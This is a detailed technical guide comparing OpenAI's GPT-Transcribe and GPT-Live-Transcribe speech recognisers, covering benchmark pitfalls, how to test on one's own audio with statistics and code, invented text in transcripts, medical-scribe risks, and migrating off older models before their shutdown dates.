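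GPT-Live-Transcribe made more errors than its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, in eight of the nine languages, and about 24% more on average. OpenAI reported 18% fewer errors on its own real-world recordings, also in nine languages. Both results can be right because the recordings are different. OpenAI hasn't released its recordings. The new model may not be better for developers who already use GPT-Realtime-Whisper for conversations in other languages.

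The delay setting might explain some of the disagreement. Mansoor and colleagues ran GPT-Live-Transcribe at `low` and `minimal` on every set, and `minimal` was less accurate on nearly all of them. The error rate rose from 8.8% to 13.6% on one reader's whispered messages, from 9.4% to 14.5% for French and from 14.0% to 20.6% for Hindi. The final text arrived no sooner at `minimal`, with a typical wait of 752 milliseconds compared with 744 at `low`, so a program that uses only the final transcript has no reason to choose `minimal`.

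There is much less evidence about accents. Superwhisper's 3.4% for Australian English is encouraging, but it covers only one accent and people reading aloud. The reader who recorded the English messages for Mansoor and colleagues deliberately switched between American, South Asian, British and Irish English. Messages that a classifier labelled as mostly South Asian had about the same error rate as the rest, but most of them were in a separate set recorded with a fan running, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the accent from that of the recording. Nobody appears to have compared either new model across speakers with different native accents, or to have published an independent test of GPT-Transcribe in any language other than English.

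### Why one model can score 3% and 19%

GPT-Transcribe has an error rate of 3.3% on Artificial Analysis' English recordings and 19.27% in OpenAI's test of 22 languages. Much of the gap comes from the difference in languages, since Superwhisper measured error rates of only 3.4% and 8.6% on two English parts of Common Voice.

A few bad results can strongly affect an average over languages. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's system wrote Urdu in Latin letters, which gave it an error rate of 102.5% for that language. Including Urdu, one of eleven languages, raised the system's average from 15.5% to 23.4%. A few languages that `whisper-1` can hardly transcribe could have similarly raised its Common Voice average to 40.37%.

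A model's average error rate can be much higher when a test includes languages it doesn't support. López, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*, measured an average error rate of 51.9% for NVIDIA's Parakeet across seven languages, including Basque, which Parakeet doesn't support. Its error rate on Artificial Analysis' English ranking is 4.5%. López and colleagues didn't test either new OpenAI model.

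The weights within an average matter too. In February Artificial Analysis (2026) published Scribe v2's results for each set of recordings: 1.6% for voice-agent speech, 1.8% for parliamentary speeches and 4.1% for earnings calls. The overall score was:

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 4.1 ≈ 2.3%

A bank that transcribes only earnings calls would do better to look at the 4.1%.

Recording quality can matter more than the choice of model. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a study of meetings with several speakers, reports average error rates of 33.7% for Scribe v2 and 46.5% for `gpt-4o-transcribe`. The same models have error rates of 2.2% and 4.0% in Artificial Analysis' ranking. People in meetings interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone, and a recogniser has to transcribe overlapping speech as a single sequence of words.

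Even with the audio and the transcript fixed, the score depends on how the tester counts. Mansoor and colleagues scored GPT-Live-Transcribe's transcripts of 73 messages, read in a quiet room, in four ways:

| What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong words, capitals and punctuation | 11.2% |
| Wrong words only | 7.3% |
| Wrong words, after standardising numbers and removing fillers | 5.7% |
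| Wrong words, compared with what the reader actually said | 5.0% |

The last row differs from the second because the reader sometimes repeated or corrected words. The script doesn't contain those extra words, so a model lost points for transcribing them. GPT-Live-Transcribe also wrote 45% of the script's digits as words, such as "seven" for "7", and these format changes made up at least 16% of its errors in English. Someone dictating an invoice might want to fix these numbers, but a search program could convert them automatically.

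Besimple AI's results show how such choices can affect a conclusion. In the first version of VoiceCodeBench, the correlation between word error rate and the recovery of exact values was −0.73, which suggests that systems with fewer word errors usually recovered more values. In the second version, Besimple AI stopped penalising harmless format differences and increased the number of systems tested from 12 to 19. The correlation weakened to −0.28, so word error rate was a poor predictor of how many values a system recovered.

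The reference transcript can also be wrong. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined VoxPopuli, a public set of European Parliament speeches. They looked for places where four recognisers all contradicted the reference, and people had independently marked 93% of those places as errors in the reference. About 3% of the words in the reference were wrong, and 40% of clips had at least one error. A perfect transcript would therefore have a word error rate of around 3% on the uncorrected set, about the same as GPT-Transcribe's overall score in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

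Some models have apparently learned to reproduce these mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues found that the highest-scoring open models often copied the faulty reference even though the audio contradicted it. Some could also fill in a number that the researchers had silenced in the audio. This lowers a model's benchmark error rate without making it better at transcribing. The researchers tested only open models, so it is unknown whether OpenAI's do the same. Artificial Analysis corrected its VoxPopuli transcripts by hand, for example restoring a "Thank you" before "Mr President", which should reduce the advantage of copying errors.

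### Which comparisons are fair

Two error rates are comparable when the systems transcribed the same recordings and the tester scored them against the same reference transcripts by the same rules. OpenAI's 19.70% and 20.33% on Common Voice appear to meet this standard, as do the entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking on any one day. GPT-Transcribe's 3.3% in that ranking and its 7.8% average from Superwhisper don't appear to be comparable, so the difference between them doesn't mean that either company made a mistake.

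Comparing scores from different dates is slightly unfair, even within one ranking, because Artificial Analysis changed its scoring rules in April and May 2026 to accept more ways of writing the same thing. Between February and November, Voxtral Small's score went from 3.0% to 2.8% and Scribe v2's from 2.3% to 2.2%, possibly without any change in the models. A new model's score is best compared with its rivals' current scores, which the launch coverage of GPT-Transcribe didn't do.

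The same model can have different error rates depending on which company runs it. Artificial Analysis lists Whisper Large v3 with a word error rate of 4.1% on fal.ai, 4.5% on Together AI and 10.1% on Replicate. All three companies start from the same published network, so the differences must come from how they run it, such as how they split long recordings. A claim that another model is more accurate than Whisper therefore means little unless the tester names the company that ran Whisper.

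Training data can also bias a test. Tu and colleagues' system had the lowest overall error rate in their comparison, at 24.7% against 40.6% for GPT-Live-Transcribe. But they had trained it partly on other recordings from several of the same collections, so its training data included similar meetings. Their comparison of OpenAI's two live models is more informative, since they built neither.

GPT-Transcribe's place in the main ranking, which covers file transcription, doesn't directly measure the accuracy of GPT-Live-Transcribe. Artificial Analysis would test the live model separately, as a streaming model, and the two tests split the audio of long calls differently.

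Vendors' claims about how much context helps are even harder to compare. Microsoft reports that keywords reduce MAI-Transcribe-1.5's word error rate by up to 30% on FLEURS, a public set of sentences read aloud in many languages. This result can't be used with OpenAI's context benchmark to determine which company's model uses context better, because Microsoft reports a relative change in word errors, while OpenAI reports an absolute change in a score for meaning. OpenAI also used different recordings and provided descriptions instead of keywords.

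Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) points out that most public benchmarks use English clips of under 30 seconds. A high rank on such a test is decent evidence that a model transcribes short English voice commands accurately, but weak evidence that it would do as well on a two-hour board meeting in Portuguese.

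## Testing the models on your own recordings

A company that records two-hour board meetings in Portuguese will learn more from a small test on its own audio than from any public ranking. The steps are much the same for every user: choosing recordings, writing correct transcripts of them, setting a pass mark, running each version more than once, scoring the output and reading the errors.

Public recordings are a poor substitute for your own, because a model may have trained on them. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a recogniser on speech affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease and stroke. With speakers who were not in its training data, it got 2.58% of characters wrong in sentences from that data and 6.42% in new sentences. Some of that gap arose because the new sentences were longer.

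### Choosing recordings and writing references

OpenAI advises developers to test with recordings that cover the conditions their application will encounter, including accents, telephone audio, dates, codes, very short utterances and interrupted speech. A random sample of last month's recordings gives roughly the right mixture. It may contain few rare cases, so it helps to add a second set of difficult recordings and report the results for that set separately.

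Filling the test with calls that users complained about favours the new model, because those calls were selected for the old model's failures. Wei and Zhao (2026) chose many of the clips in *KeyASRBench*, a test of names and technical phrases, because three particular recognisers had made mistakes on them. Those three had phrase error rates 9 to 11 points higher on these clips than on a small control set chosen without looking at any recogniser's output. For four other systems, the difference was only 2 to 7 points. The two sets also came from different sources, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

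Next, someone has to listen to each recording and write a reference transcript. Correcting a draft from one of the models under test is quicker, but the listener may miss plausible mistakes, which would bias the results towards that model. Mansoor and colleagues used a reasonable shortcut, a program that suggested a change to the script wherever several recognisers' transcripts departed from it in the same way. A listener accepted or rejected each suggestion. To check for bias, the researchers rebuilt the reference eleven times, each time leaving out one system's transcripts, and no system's error rate rose by more than 0.3 points.

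Some speech is too unclear for anyone to write a reliable reference transcript. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented text, the person who settled disagreements between annotators marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. Leaving such passages out of the score is better than guessing. The tester should also decide at this stage whether to count fillers and repeated words.

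### Setting the pass mark and comparing three versions

Testers should set the pass mark before they see any results. A clinic might require the new model to get more names right than the old one, make no more dosage errors than the old one, and produce no text when nobody speaks. Nguyen and colleagues set such rules in advance and applied them to speakers they had not used to choose between models. This stopped them from adopting changes that suited only one group of speakers. Even so, their error rate on the official hidden test was about 1.29 times the rate on the speakers they had used to choose between models. Anyone who improves a keyword list by studying test errors should likewise keep some recordings back for a final check.

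The speakers who are hardest to understand need a separate pass mark. Several of the changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried had no effect overall but made results worse for people with slow or severely affected speech. An average can easily hide this because error rates vary so much between speakers. Before the extra training, their recogniser got 2.4% of characters wrong for the group that was easiest to understand and 51.9% for the group that was hardest.

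OpenAI recommends transcribing the same clips with the old model, with the new model alone, and with the new model plus context (a description, keywords or language hints). This separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the context. A developer who changes both at once could end up maintaining a keyword list that doesn't help, or miss that the new model is worse than the old one without the list.

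If the old program already sends a prompt or language hint, the middle version should send the same one to the new model. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of losing context. The final version changes up to three fields, so finding out which one helped requires adding them one at a time. The keywords must come from information available before the recording, such as an appointment list, and not from the reference transcript.

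Each version should run at least three times, because the output can vary. Cochran and colleagues saw large differences when they repeated four of their cassette transcriptions. Mansoor and colleagues' results include two runs of GPT-Live-Transcribe at the same delay setting. The word error rates were 7.3% and 7.4% on 73 English messages, but 4.4% and 6.5% on 20 German clips, and 11.8% and 14.0% on 20 Hindi clips. A tester who runs each version only once on 20 clips could therefore mistake a random two-point difference for an improvement.

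With three runs, a simple rule is to count a name as right if at least two runs got it right. For dangerous errors, it makes sense to count even one bad run as a failure, since a real user gets only one transcript. Transcribing 100 minutes of audio three times with GPT-Transcribe costs $1.35, so nearly all the expense is the listener's time.

### Is the difference real?

Suppose the recordings contain 200 spoken names. The old model gets 170 right (85%) and the new one gets 182 (91%):

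| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 164 | 6 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 12 |

The new model fixes 18 names and breaks six. The other 176 names don't help to show which model is better, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is:

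p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24 changes. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A result at least this lopsided would occur in about 2% of tests of two equally good models, so luck is a fairly poor explanation. An unpaired comparison of 85% with 91%, which treats the models as if they had heard different names, would give a p-value of about 0.06.

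Half as many names would probably have been too few. At the same rates, 100 names would give nine fixes and three breaks, and p would be 0.15. With fewer than six changes, p can't fall below 0.05 even if every change is a fix.

The calculation also assumes that the 24 changes are independent, which is doubtful if they come from a few people. Someone with an unusual accent, or a bad microphone, can produce the same fix again and again. Suppose the 200 names came from five speakers:

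| Speaker | Names spoken | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 13 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Without speaker A's recordings, the new model corrects five of the old model's errors in names and makes five new ones. The test shows that the new model is better for speaker A, but gives hardly any evidence about whether it will be better for the next caller.

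Nguyen and colleagues' advice is to "count speakers, not recordings". They had 4,510 recordings from 41 speakers on their selection panel, and many of the gains they measured were still smaller than the uncertainty between speakers. Those gains rarely held up with other people. To measure this uncertainty, they drew speakers at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result each time. This code does the same for names and also computes the paired test:

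```python
import random
from math import comb

def paired_p(fixed, broken):
    n, k = fixed + broken, min(fixed, broken)
    tail = sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(k + 1))
    return min(1, 2 * tail / 2**n)

def speaker_interval(results, rounds=2000):
    # results: {speaker: [(old_right, new_right), ...]}, using 1 and 0
    people, gains = list(results), []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        drawn = random.choices(people, k=len(people))
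        pairs = [pair for who in drawn for pair in results[who]]
        gains.append(100 * sum(new - old for old, new in pairs) / len(pairs))
    gains.sort()
    return gains[int(0.025 * rounds)], gains[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

For the five speakers above, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 18, so the test is inconclusive. Even that interval is too narrow, because five people are too few for the method to work well.

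A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many speakers to recruit. If each speaker says m names and ρ (rho) measures how alike one speaker's results are, then n names are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, which is only a guess, 200 names from five speakers give about as much information as 41 independent names, while 200 names from 40 speakers give about as much as 143. It is therefore better to record five names from each of 40 people than 40 names from each of five.

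### Errors that word error rate hides

Word error rate counts every error equally, so a transcript with a lower rate can be more dangerous. For example, a doctor dictates a 400-word note that includes "do not restart the warfarin" and "15 milligrams of morphine". One transcript leaves out "not" and writes "50" for "15". Those two errors could kill the patient, but they give a word error rate of only 0.5%. Another transcript gets both instructions right but leaves out "the" twelve times, for a rate of 3%.

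An obvious remedy is to give serious errors more weight, but as Wei and Zhao point out, it's unclear whether a wrong name should cost two, five or ten times as much as a wrong filler. A high enough number of correct fillers could also make up for a wrong dose. It seems better to count errors in groups and give each group its own limit:

| Group | Examples | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Wrong dose, dropped "not", wrong patient | None in the test |
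| Costly | Wrong order number, email address or surname | Fewer than the old model |
| Harmless | Missing "um", different comma | No limit |

If a model makes no mistakes on n doses in the first group, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That is 3% for 100 doses and 1% for 300.

Names are worth scoring separately for a similar reason. In Mansoor and colleagues' English messages, GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote 90.2% of the words in names correctly, compared with 95.7% of other words. That gap could be chance, given how many systems they compared. Even if the gap is real, it barely changes the overall error rate, because names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words.

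They also recommend reporting missing words separately from wrong ones. One of their rules flags any run of five or more missing words, and another flags a transcript that lacks its last three words. On whispered speech, AssemblyAI's newer model and Zoom's had similar error rates, but AssemblyAI's cut off the end of four of the 16 messages and Zoom's cut off none. A missing ending leaves no visible gap, so someone who reads only the transcript is unlikely to notice it.

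KeyASRBench measures whether whole phrases survive. In one of its sentences, a recogniser wrote "Cloud Code" for the product name Claude Code. The sentence had a word error rate of only 1.69%, but a search for the product wouldn't find it. Wei and Zhao therefore count a phrase as right only if all of it is there:

phrase error rate = (missing phrases + extra phrases) / phrases spoken

Their main set has ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts, roundtables and technical discussions. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, picked one to three important phrases from each reference, and people reviewed and spot-checked its choices. This produced 4,723 spoken phrases in 1,501 clips. None of the seven recognisers received a keyword list. These are the English results for four of them:

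| System | Word error rate | Phrase error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.95% | 14.87% |
| StepAudio 3 ASR Max | 6.27% | 7.51% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 8.52% | 22.20% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 8.74% | 16.66% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest word error rate but loses about twice as many phrases as StepAudio. The clips were deliberately difficult, and the set was partly built around the Qwen models' mistakes. But even on the control set, all seven systems had phrase error rates between 10.65% and 27.31%. The two measures differ partly because an error in any word damages the whole phrase. If a recogniser gets each word wrong 5% of the time, independently, it will damage about 14% of three-word phrases.

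Wei and Zhao didn't test GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe. They keep the recordings private, so others can copy their method but can't run the same test.

The method needs two changes for medical or legal use. KeyASRBench counts phrases without checking where they appear, so it records no error when a drug name moves from one patient to another. It would also miss a dropped "not" unless the chosen phrase includes that word. A tester can mark "not allergic to penicillin" as one phrase and check that it appears in the right place. The scoring program also has to match complete numbers, as KeyASRBench's does, because a plain text search for "5 mg" will find it inside "15 mg" and count a wrong dose as correct.

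### Text that nobody said

Recognisers sometimes write fluent text when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. Word error rate can't measure this on a silent recording, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. The usual measure is the share of clips containing only silence or noise for which the recogniser writes any text.

Most of the early evidence about invented text concerns Whisper. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented content. Roughly 38% of those cases involved potentially harmful or misleading statements, and long pauses made the problem worse. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3%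 of the recordings it tested that contained no speech.

Newer recognisers still write text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of noise-only files, and a FunASR model did so for 29.3%. The problem seems much rarer on ordinary speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports invented text in only 0.014% of English samples for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-ASR. A test of only clear speech will therefore probably miss the problem, but a recording of an empty room may reveal it quickly.

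Recognisers can also invent text while people are talking. Barański and colleagues had annotators check seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper, on 3,611 clips from earnings calls. The share of clips with invented text ranged from 21.4% to 43.8% across the recognisers. These rates are far higher than users should expect, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. But the errors came from real speech, and one occurred in a transcript with a word error rate of only 6.25%.

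Mansoor and colleagues gave GPT-Live-Transcribe ten clips of silence and background noise, and it produced no text at either of the two delay settings they tried. `whisper-1` produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." GPT-Live-Transcribe's result is encouraging, but ten clips are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Nobody appears to have published a hallucination rate for GPT-Transcribe, and OpenAI gave none for either model in its launch announcement. The company's closest result is for a December 2025 version of `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, which hallucinated about 90% less than Whisper v2 and 70% less than earlier GPT-4o transcription models in an internal test with background noise and silence (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). Salama gives no absolute rates, and GPT-Transcribe may behave differently.

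This gap is cheap to fill, since transcribing 300 ten-second clips of empty rooms, typing, hold music and coughing with GPT-Transcribe costs about 23 cents. The set should also include long pauses between sentences and real short phrases such as "thank you", because a model can avoid inventing text by ignoring speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that the version of Whisper that was best at outputting no text when nobody spoke also recovered the fewest genuine phrases and deleted 58% of repeated speech.

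Removing silence before transcription has the same drawback. When Mansoor and colleagues used the Silero speech detector to discard apparent silence, Whisper stopped writing text for the silent clips, but its word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN VAD, the error rate rose only to 10.7%, but Whisper still wrote text for two of the ten silent clips. Tests of audio filtered this way should include quiet speakers.

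### When mistakes can harm people

A clinic should test the finished medical note as well as the transcript, because an accurate transcript can still lead to a wrong note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggests a thumb splint, then decides on a wrist brace instead. The AI scribe, which listens to the consultation and writes the note, recorded that the splint had been applied. A perfect transcript would have contained both remarks, so the mistake may well have come from the step that summarized the conversation.

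Transcription errors also reach patients' records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found both kinds of error. Twenty-seven AI scribe products are in use, and none is approved as a medical device. They may run on speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI, but a clinic that builds its own scribe on GPT-Transcribe faces the same risk.

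The recording is the only way to settle what someone said, so the clinic should keep it at least until a person has checked the note. Keeping it longer helps if a patient later disputes the note, but also creates a store of sensitive conversations. *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026) calls for rules on privacy and on who controls such recordings. Before making the first recording, a clinic needs to decide who may listen to the audio and when to delete it.

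Whoever reviews the note should have been in the room or have access to the audio. Invented sentences are usually fluent, so a tired clinician can easily miss one. The clinic can also test its reviewers by planting a few errors in practice notes and counting how many they catch. If they miss a third of the wrong doses, having a human check every note offers much less protection than it seems to.

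Reviewers rarely have time to replay everything, and GPT-Transcribe returns no confidence scores to help them choose what to check. Scores would still miss some errors. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper produces confident transcripts for both speech and non-speech. The best automatic detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the clips with invented text, and nearly half of its warnings were false. It also needs access to the model's internal signals, which OpenAI doesn't expose for GPT-Transcribe.

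A more practical method is to run a second recogniser and highlight the places where the two transcripts differ. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 would add about $100 per thousand hours of audio at its November price. Barański and colleagues similarly used disagreement between recognisers to find difficult audio. A second recogniser from a different company is a better choice, because the three standard versions of Whisper in their study tended to invent the same phrases. Agreement doesn't prove that a passage is right, because all seven recognisers in the study invented thirteen words and phrases in common, including "okay" and "thank you".

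So some passages need a listener even when both transcripts agree. A program can flag every dose, drug name and "no" or "not", along with any text from a stretch where a speech detector found no speech. Because GPT-Transcribe doesn't return timestamps, the program should split the recording at pauses into short pieces and store each piece with its text. A reviewer can then click on "15 milligrams" and hear the half-minute of audio it came from. For the few instructions where a mistake could kill someone, the clinician should also check the dose against the prescription, which doesn't depend on the recording.

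## Replacing the older OpenAI models before they shut down

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI announced that four of its speech recognisers and its file translation service will stop working on 26 February 2027. The recognisers are `whisper-1`, `gpt-4o-transcribe`, `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` and `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize`, which adds speaker labels. The translation service (`/v1/audio/translations`) turns recordings in other languages into English text. On 1 December OpenAI's guide still listed the February date.

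After the shutdown, programs that still call these models will get errors. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model longer by arranging dedicated capacity, but it doesn't publish a price and refers them to its sales team.

OpenAI's August notice gave developers six months, the minimum it promises for generally available models. The timing was still bad for some developers, because only 29 days earlier OpenAI had told them in its migration guide to keep `whisper-1` for subtitle files, the translation service for English text and `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize` for speaker labels. OpenAI now recommends replacing all four recognisers with GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe, but neither offers these features.

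Two related models shut down sooner. The March 2025 version of `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` ends on 20 January. OpenAI recommends replacing it with the December 2025 version, but that lasts only 37 days longer, so moving straight to GPT-Transcribe makes more sense. GPT-4.1, the text model that OpenAI's sample code uses to correct spelling in transcripts, ends on 14 January. A developer who copied that sample could lose the correction step six weeks before the transcription model shuts down.

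GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the previous live model, isn't on the shutdown list. A program can check for new dates by requesting `/v1/models` and reading each model's optional `shutdown_date` field.

### Azure's earlier dates

Customers who use the older models through Microsoft's Azure service have less time. Microsoft's schedule from June 2026 gives these dates:

| Model | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|
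| `whisper-1` (`whisper` on Azure) | 26 February 2027 | 15 December 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-transcribe` | 26 February 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize` | 26 February 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, March 2025 version | 20 January 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe`, December 2025 version | 26 February 2027 | 15 December 2026 |

Digital Matters' *Transcription Model Retirement Dates for Captioning* (2026) repeated the October date ten days before that date. Microsoft has changed its dates before, though. In a support thread started by Müller (2025), a Microsoft moderator gave 14 January 2026 as the new date for `gpt-4o-transcribe`, nine months earlier than the June schedule's date. Azure customers should check the date on their own deployment, and counting on another extension would be unwise.

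Microsoft lists GPT-Transcribe on Azure in only three regions (Canada Central, France Central and India South) but says it will add more. It also lists an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 3,000 English words or 20 minutes of speech. If that limit applies to each request, the transcript of an hour's lecture would stop early. Sending one long recording and checking the end of the transcript would show whether it does.

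Microsoft says Azure's government clouds usually offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Customers there need to have their test recordings ready before the overlap begins.

### Timestamps and subtitle files

The closest substitute for `whisper-1`'s word times and subtitle files is the same model on one's own computer, since OpenAI describes `whisper-1` as running its open-source Whisper V2. With the free Whisper software installed, one command produces a subtitle file:

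`whisper lecture.mp3 --model large-v2 --word_timestamps True --output_format srt`

This version's 1.55 billion parameters take up about 3.1 GB at two bytes each. The software needs more memory to run, so a computer with a good graphics card is the practical choice. Someone also has to maintain the system and handle periods of high demand.

Nobody can withdraw a copy of Whisper that is already on the user's computer, although its output may not match OpenAI's exactly and it will still produce text where the audio is silent.

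A service that wants GPT-Transcribe's better text can add the times afterwards with forced alignment. The aligner, such as the free Montreal Forced Aligner, takes the recording and the finished transcript and works out when each word occurred. It cuts the sound into short frames and estimates how well each frame fits each speech sound. Here are invented figures for the word "no", in five frames of 20 milliseconds:

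| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "n" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fit with "o" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The aligner knows that "n" comes before "o", so it only has to find where one gives way to the other. It multiplies the figures for each possibility:

change after frame 2: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35

change after frame 3: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23

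The change after frame 2 fits best, so the "o" starts 40 milliseconds into the word. Running the same search on a whole lecture gives every word's start and end times.

This method's weakness is that it depends on an accurate transcript. If GPT-Transcribe writes a keyword that nobody said, the aligner will still assign it a time. If GPT-Transcribe drops a sentence, the words on either side may stretch to cover the gap, and a caption will stay on screen while the lecturer says something else. Words that match the audio unusually badly are worth checking. The aligner also needs a model of each language's sounds, and "15" may have to be written as "fifteen" before the aligner can match it to the audio.

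If no aligner exists for a language, a program can transcribe the audio with both Whisper and GPT-Transcribe, then add Whisper's timestamps to GPT-Transcribe's words. It matches the two transcripts word by word, as a word error rate calculation does, copies the timestamps of the words they share, and estimates the others from the timestamps of neighbouring words. The estimates are least accurate where the transcripts disagree for several words in a row.

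### Speaker labels

Developers had already complained about `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize` in replies to OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize*. Two reported that it skipped speech the older model had caught. Another set the language to Danish and got a mixture of Danish and English ("We are til gengæld uh mobile when they…"). One developer would not adopt the model without a way to set the minimum and maximum number of speakers, because such systems often detect people who aren't there.

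OpenAI's guide still has no setting to cap the number of speakers. Developers can supply clips of up to four known speakers, each two to ten seconds long, to help name them, but the clips don't cap the total.

Developers have since discussed the shutdown on OpenAI's forum, where a thread about the model's deprecation and its `diarized_json` format had five replies by 2 November. A month later, OpenAI's guide still listed no replacement with speaker labels. OpenAI's sample program for meeting notes also calls the model that will soon be shut down.

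The usual free substitute is pyannote, a tool that works out who spoke when. It finds stretches of speech, computes a numerical summary of the voice in each, and groups similar voices. It also lets the user set the number of speakers, as the developer on the forum wanted. A developer in another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Best solution for Whisper diarization/speaker labeling?*, wrote that many people pair pyannote with Whisper but that the result "isn't 100% accurate".

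Pyannote doesn't produce text, so a program has to match its stretches to the words by time. Because GPT-Transcribe gives no times, speaker labels also require an aligner. Small timing errors can then assign a short answer to the wrong speaker. Suppose a nurse finishes asking about an allergy at 4.2 seconds and the patient says "No" from 4.3 to 4.5. If the aligner places that word 0.3 seconds too early, the program will attribute the patient's answer to the nurse.

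An alternative is to run pyannote first, cut the recording wherever the speaker changes and send each piece to GPT-Transcribe. This avoids alignment, but many pieces will contain only one or two words, with no context. Overlapping speech is a problem with both methods.

Phone systems and video calls can often save each person on a separate track, which is better than any of these tools. A program can transcribe the tracks one by one, and each track shows who is speaking. With two people, this doubles the price of transcribing an hour-long call with GPT-Transcribe from 27 cents to 54. The program still needs approximate times to put the remarks in order. Each track also contains long silences, so it is important to check for invented text.

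### Translating a finished recording into English

OpenAI's replacement for file translation is GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates live speech. The program has to open a translation session, stream the recording into it and collect the translation from a series of events, so just changing the model name in an old request won't work. A two-hour film takes two hours to translate if the program sends the audio at normal speed. Microsoft has documented the same model on Azure since May.

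It is also expensive. The price tracker ChangeRadar listed it at $0.034 a minute in August, or $204 for 100 hours of audio. The same audio costs $36 with `whisper-1`, at $0.006 a minute.

Most archives would probably do better to transcribe the recording with GPT-Transcribe and translate the text with a language model. Transcribing 100 hours costs $27, plus the language model's fee. The drawback is that the language model has no access to the recording. If GPT-Transcribe confuses two words that sound alike, the language model will turn the mistake into good English, and someone reading only the translation is unlikely to notice. The original transcript is therefore worth keeping.

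Translating subtitles one caption at a time can produce nonsense, because a German sentence may end with a verb that English needs near the beginning. A program should translate whole sentences and then divide the English text over the time the German sentence took.

Run locally, Whisper can translate speech into English with the `--task translate` option and write English subtitles directly. The `large-v2` model supports this, but the faster `turbo` model was not built for translation and returns text in the original language.

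### Using another company's service

A service that returns timestamps and speaker labels with the text avoids this assembly. Syftly's *Best transcription API with word-level timestamps* lists ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Deepgram and Speechmatics among the companies that provide timestamps for each word, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 also includes speaker labels. Some of these services are also more accurate than GPT-Transcribe in English. Syftly ranks them by general accuracy because nobody has independently tested how precise their timestamps are. A subtitle company would have to measure that itself.

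Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 also labels speakers, but its low price is an introductory offer that lasts until the end of 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription*. A customer who moves in February should budget for a higher price.

Switching to another provider requires a new contract, a new privacy review and new code to read the results. For a small team that needs speaker labels, switching is still likely to be less work than maintaining a recogniser, an aligner and pyannote. A hospital whose recordings must not leave the building has a stronger reason to run these tools itself.

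### A safe changeover for a subtitle service

A company might subtitle 200 one-hour lectures a week by sending each one to `whisper-1` and publishing the SRT subtitle file it returns. At the listed prices, switching to GPT-Transcribe would cut its weekly bill from $72 to $54. That saving is too small to justify the work, so the reasons to switch are the deadline and better text.

To list the features it uses, the company should search its code and settings for the old model names and for `srt`, `vtt`, `verbose_json`, `timestamp_granularities`, `diarized_json` and `/translations`. It should also ask its suppliers which models they use. A program that rarely runs, such as one that makes English subtitles for one foreign-language lecture a month, is easy to miss.

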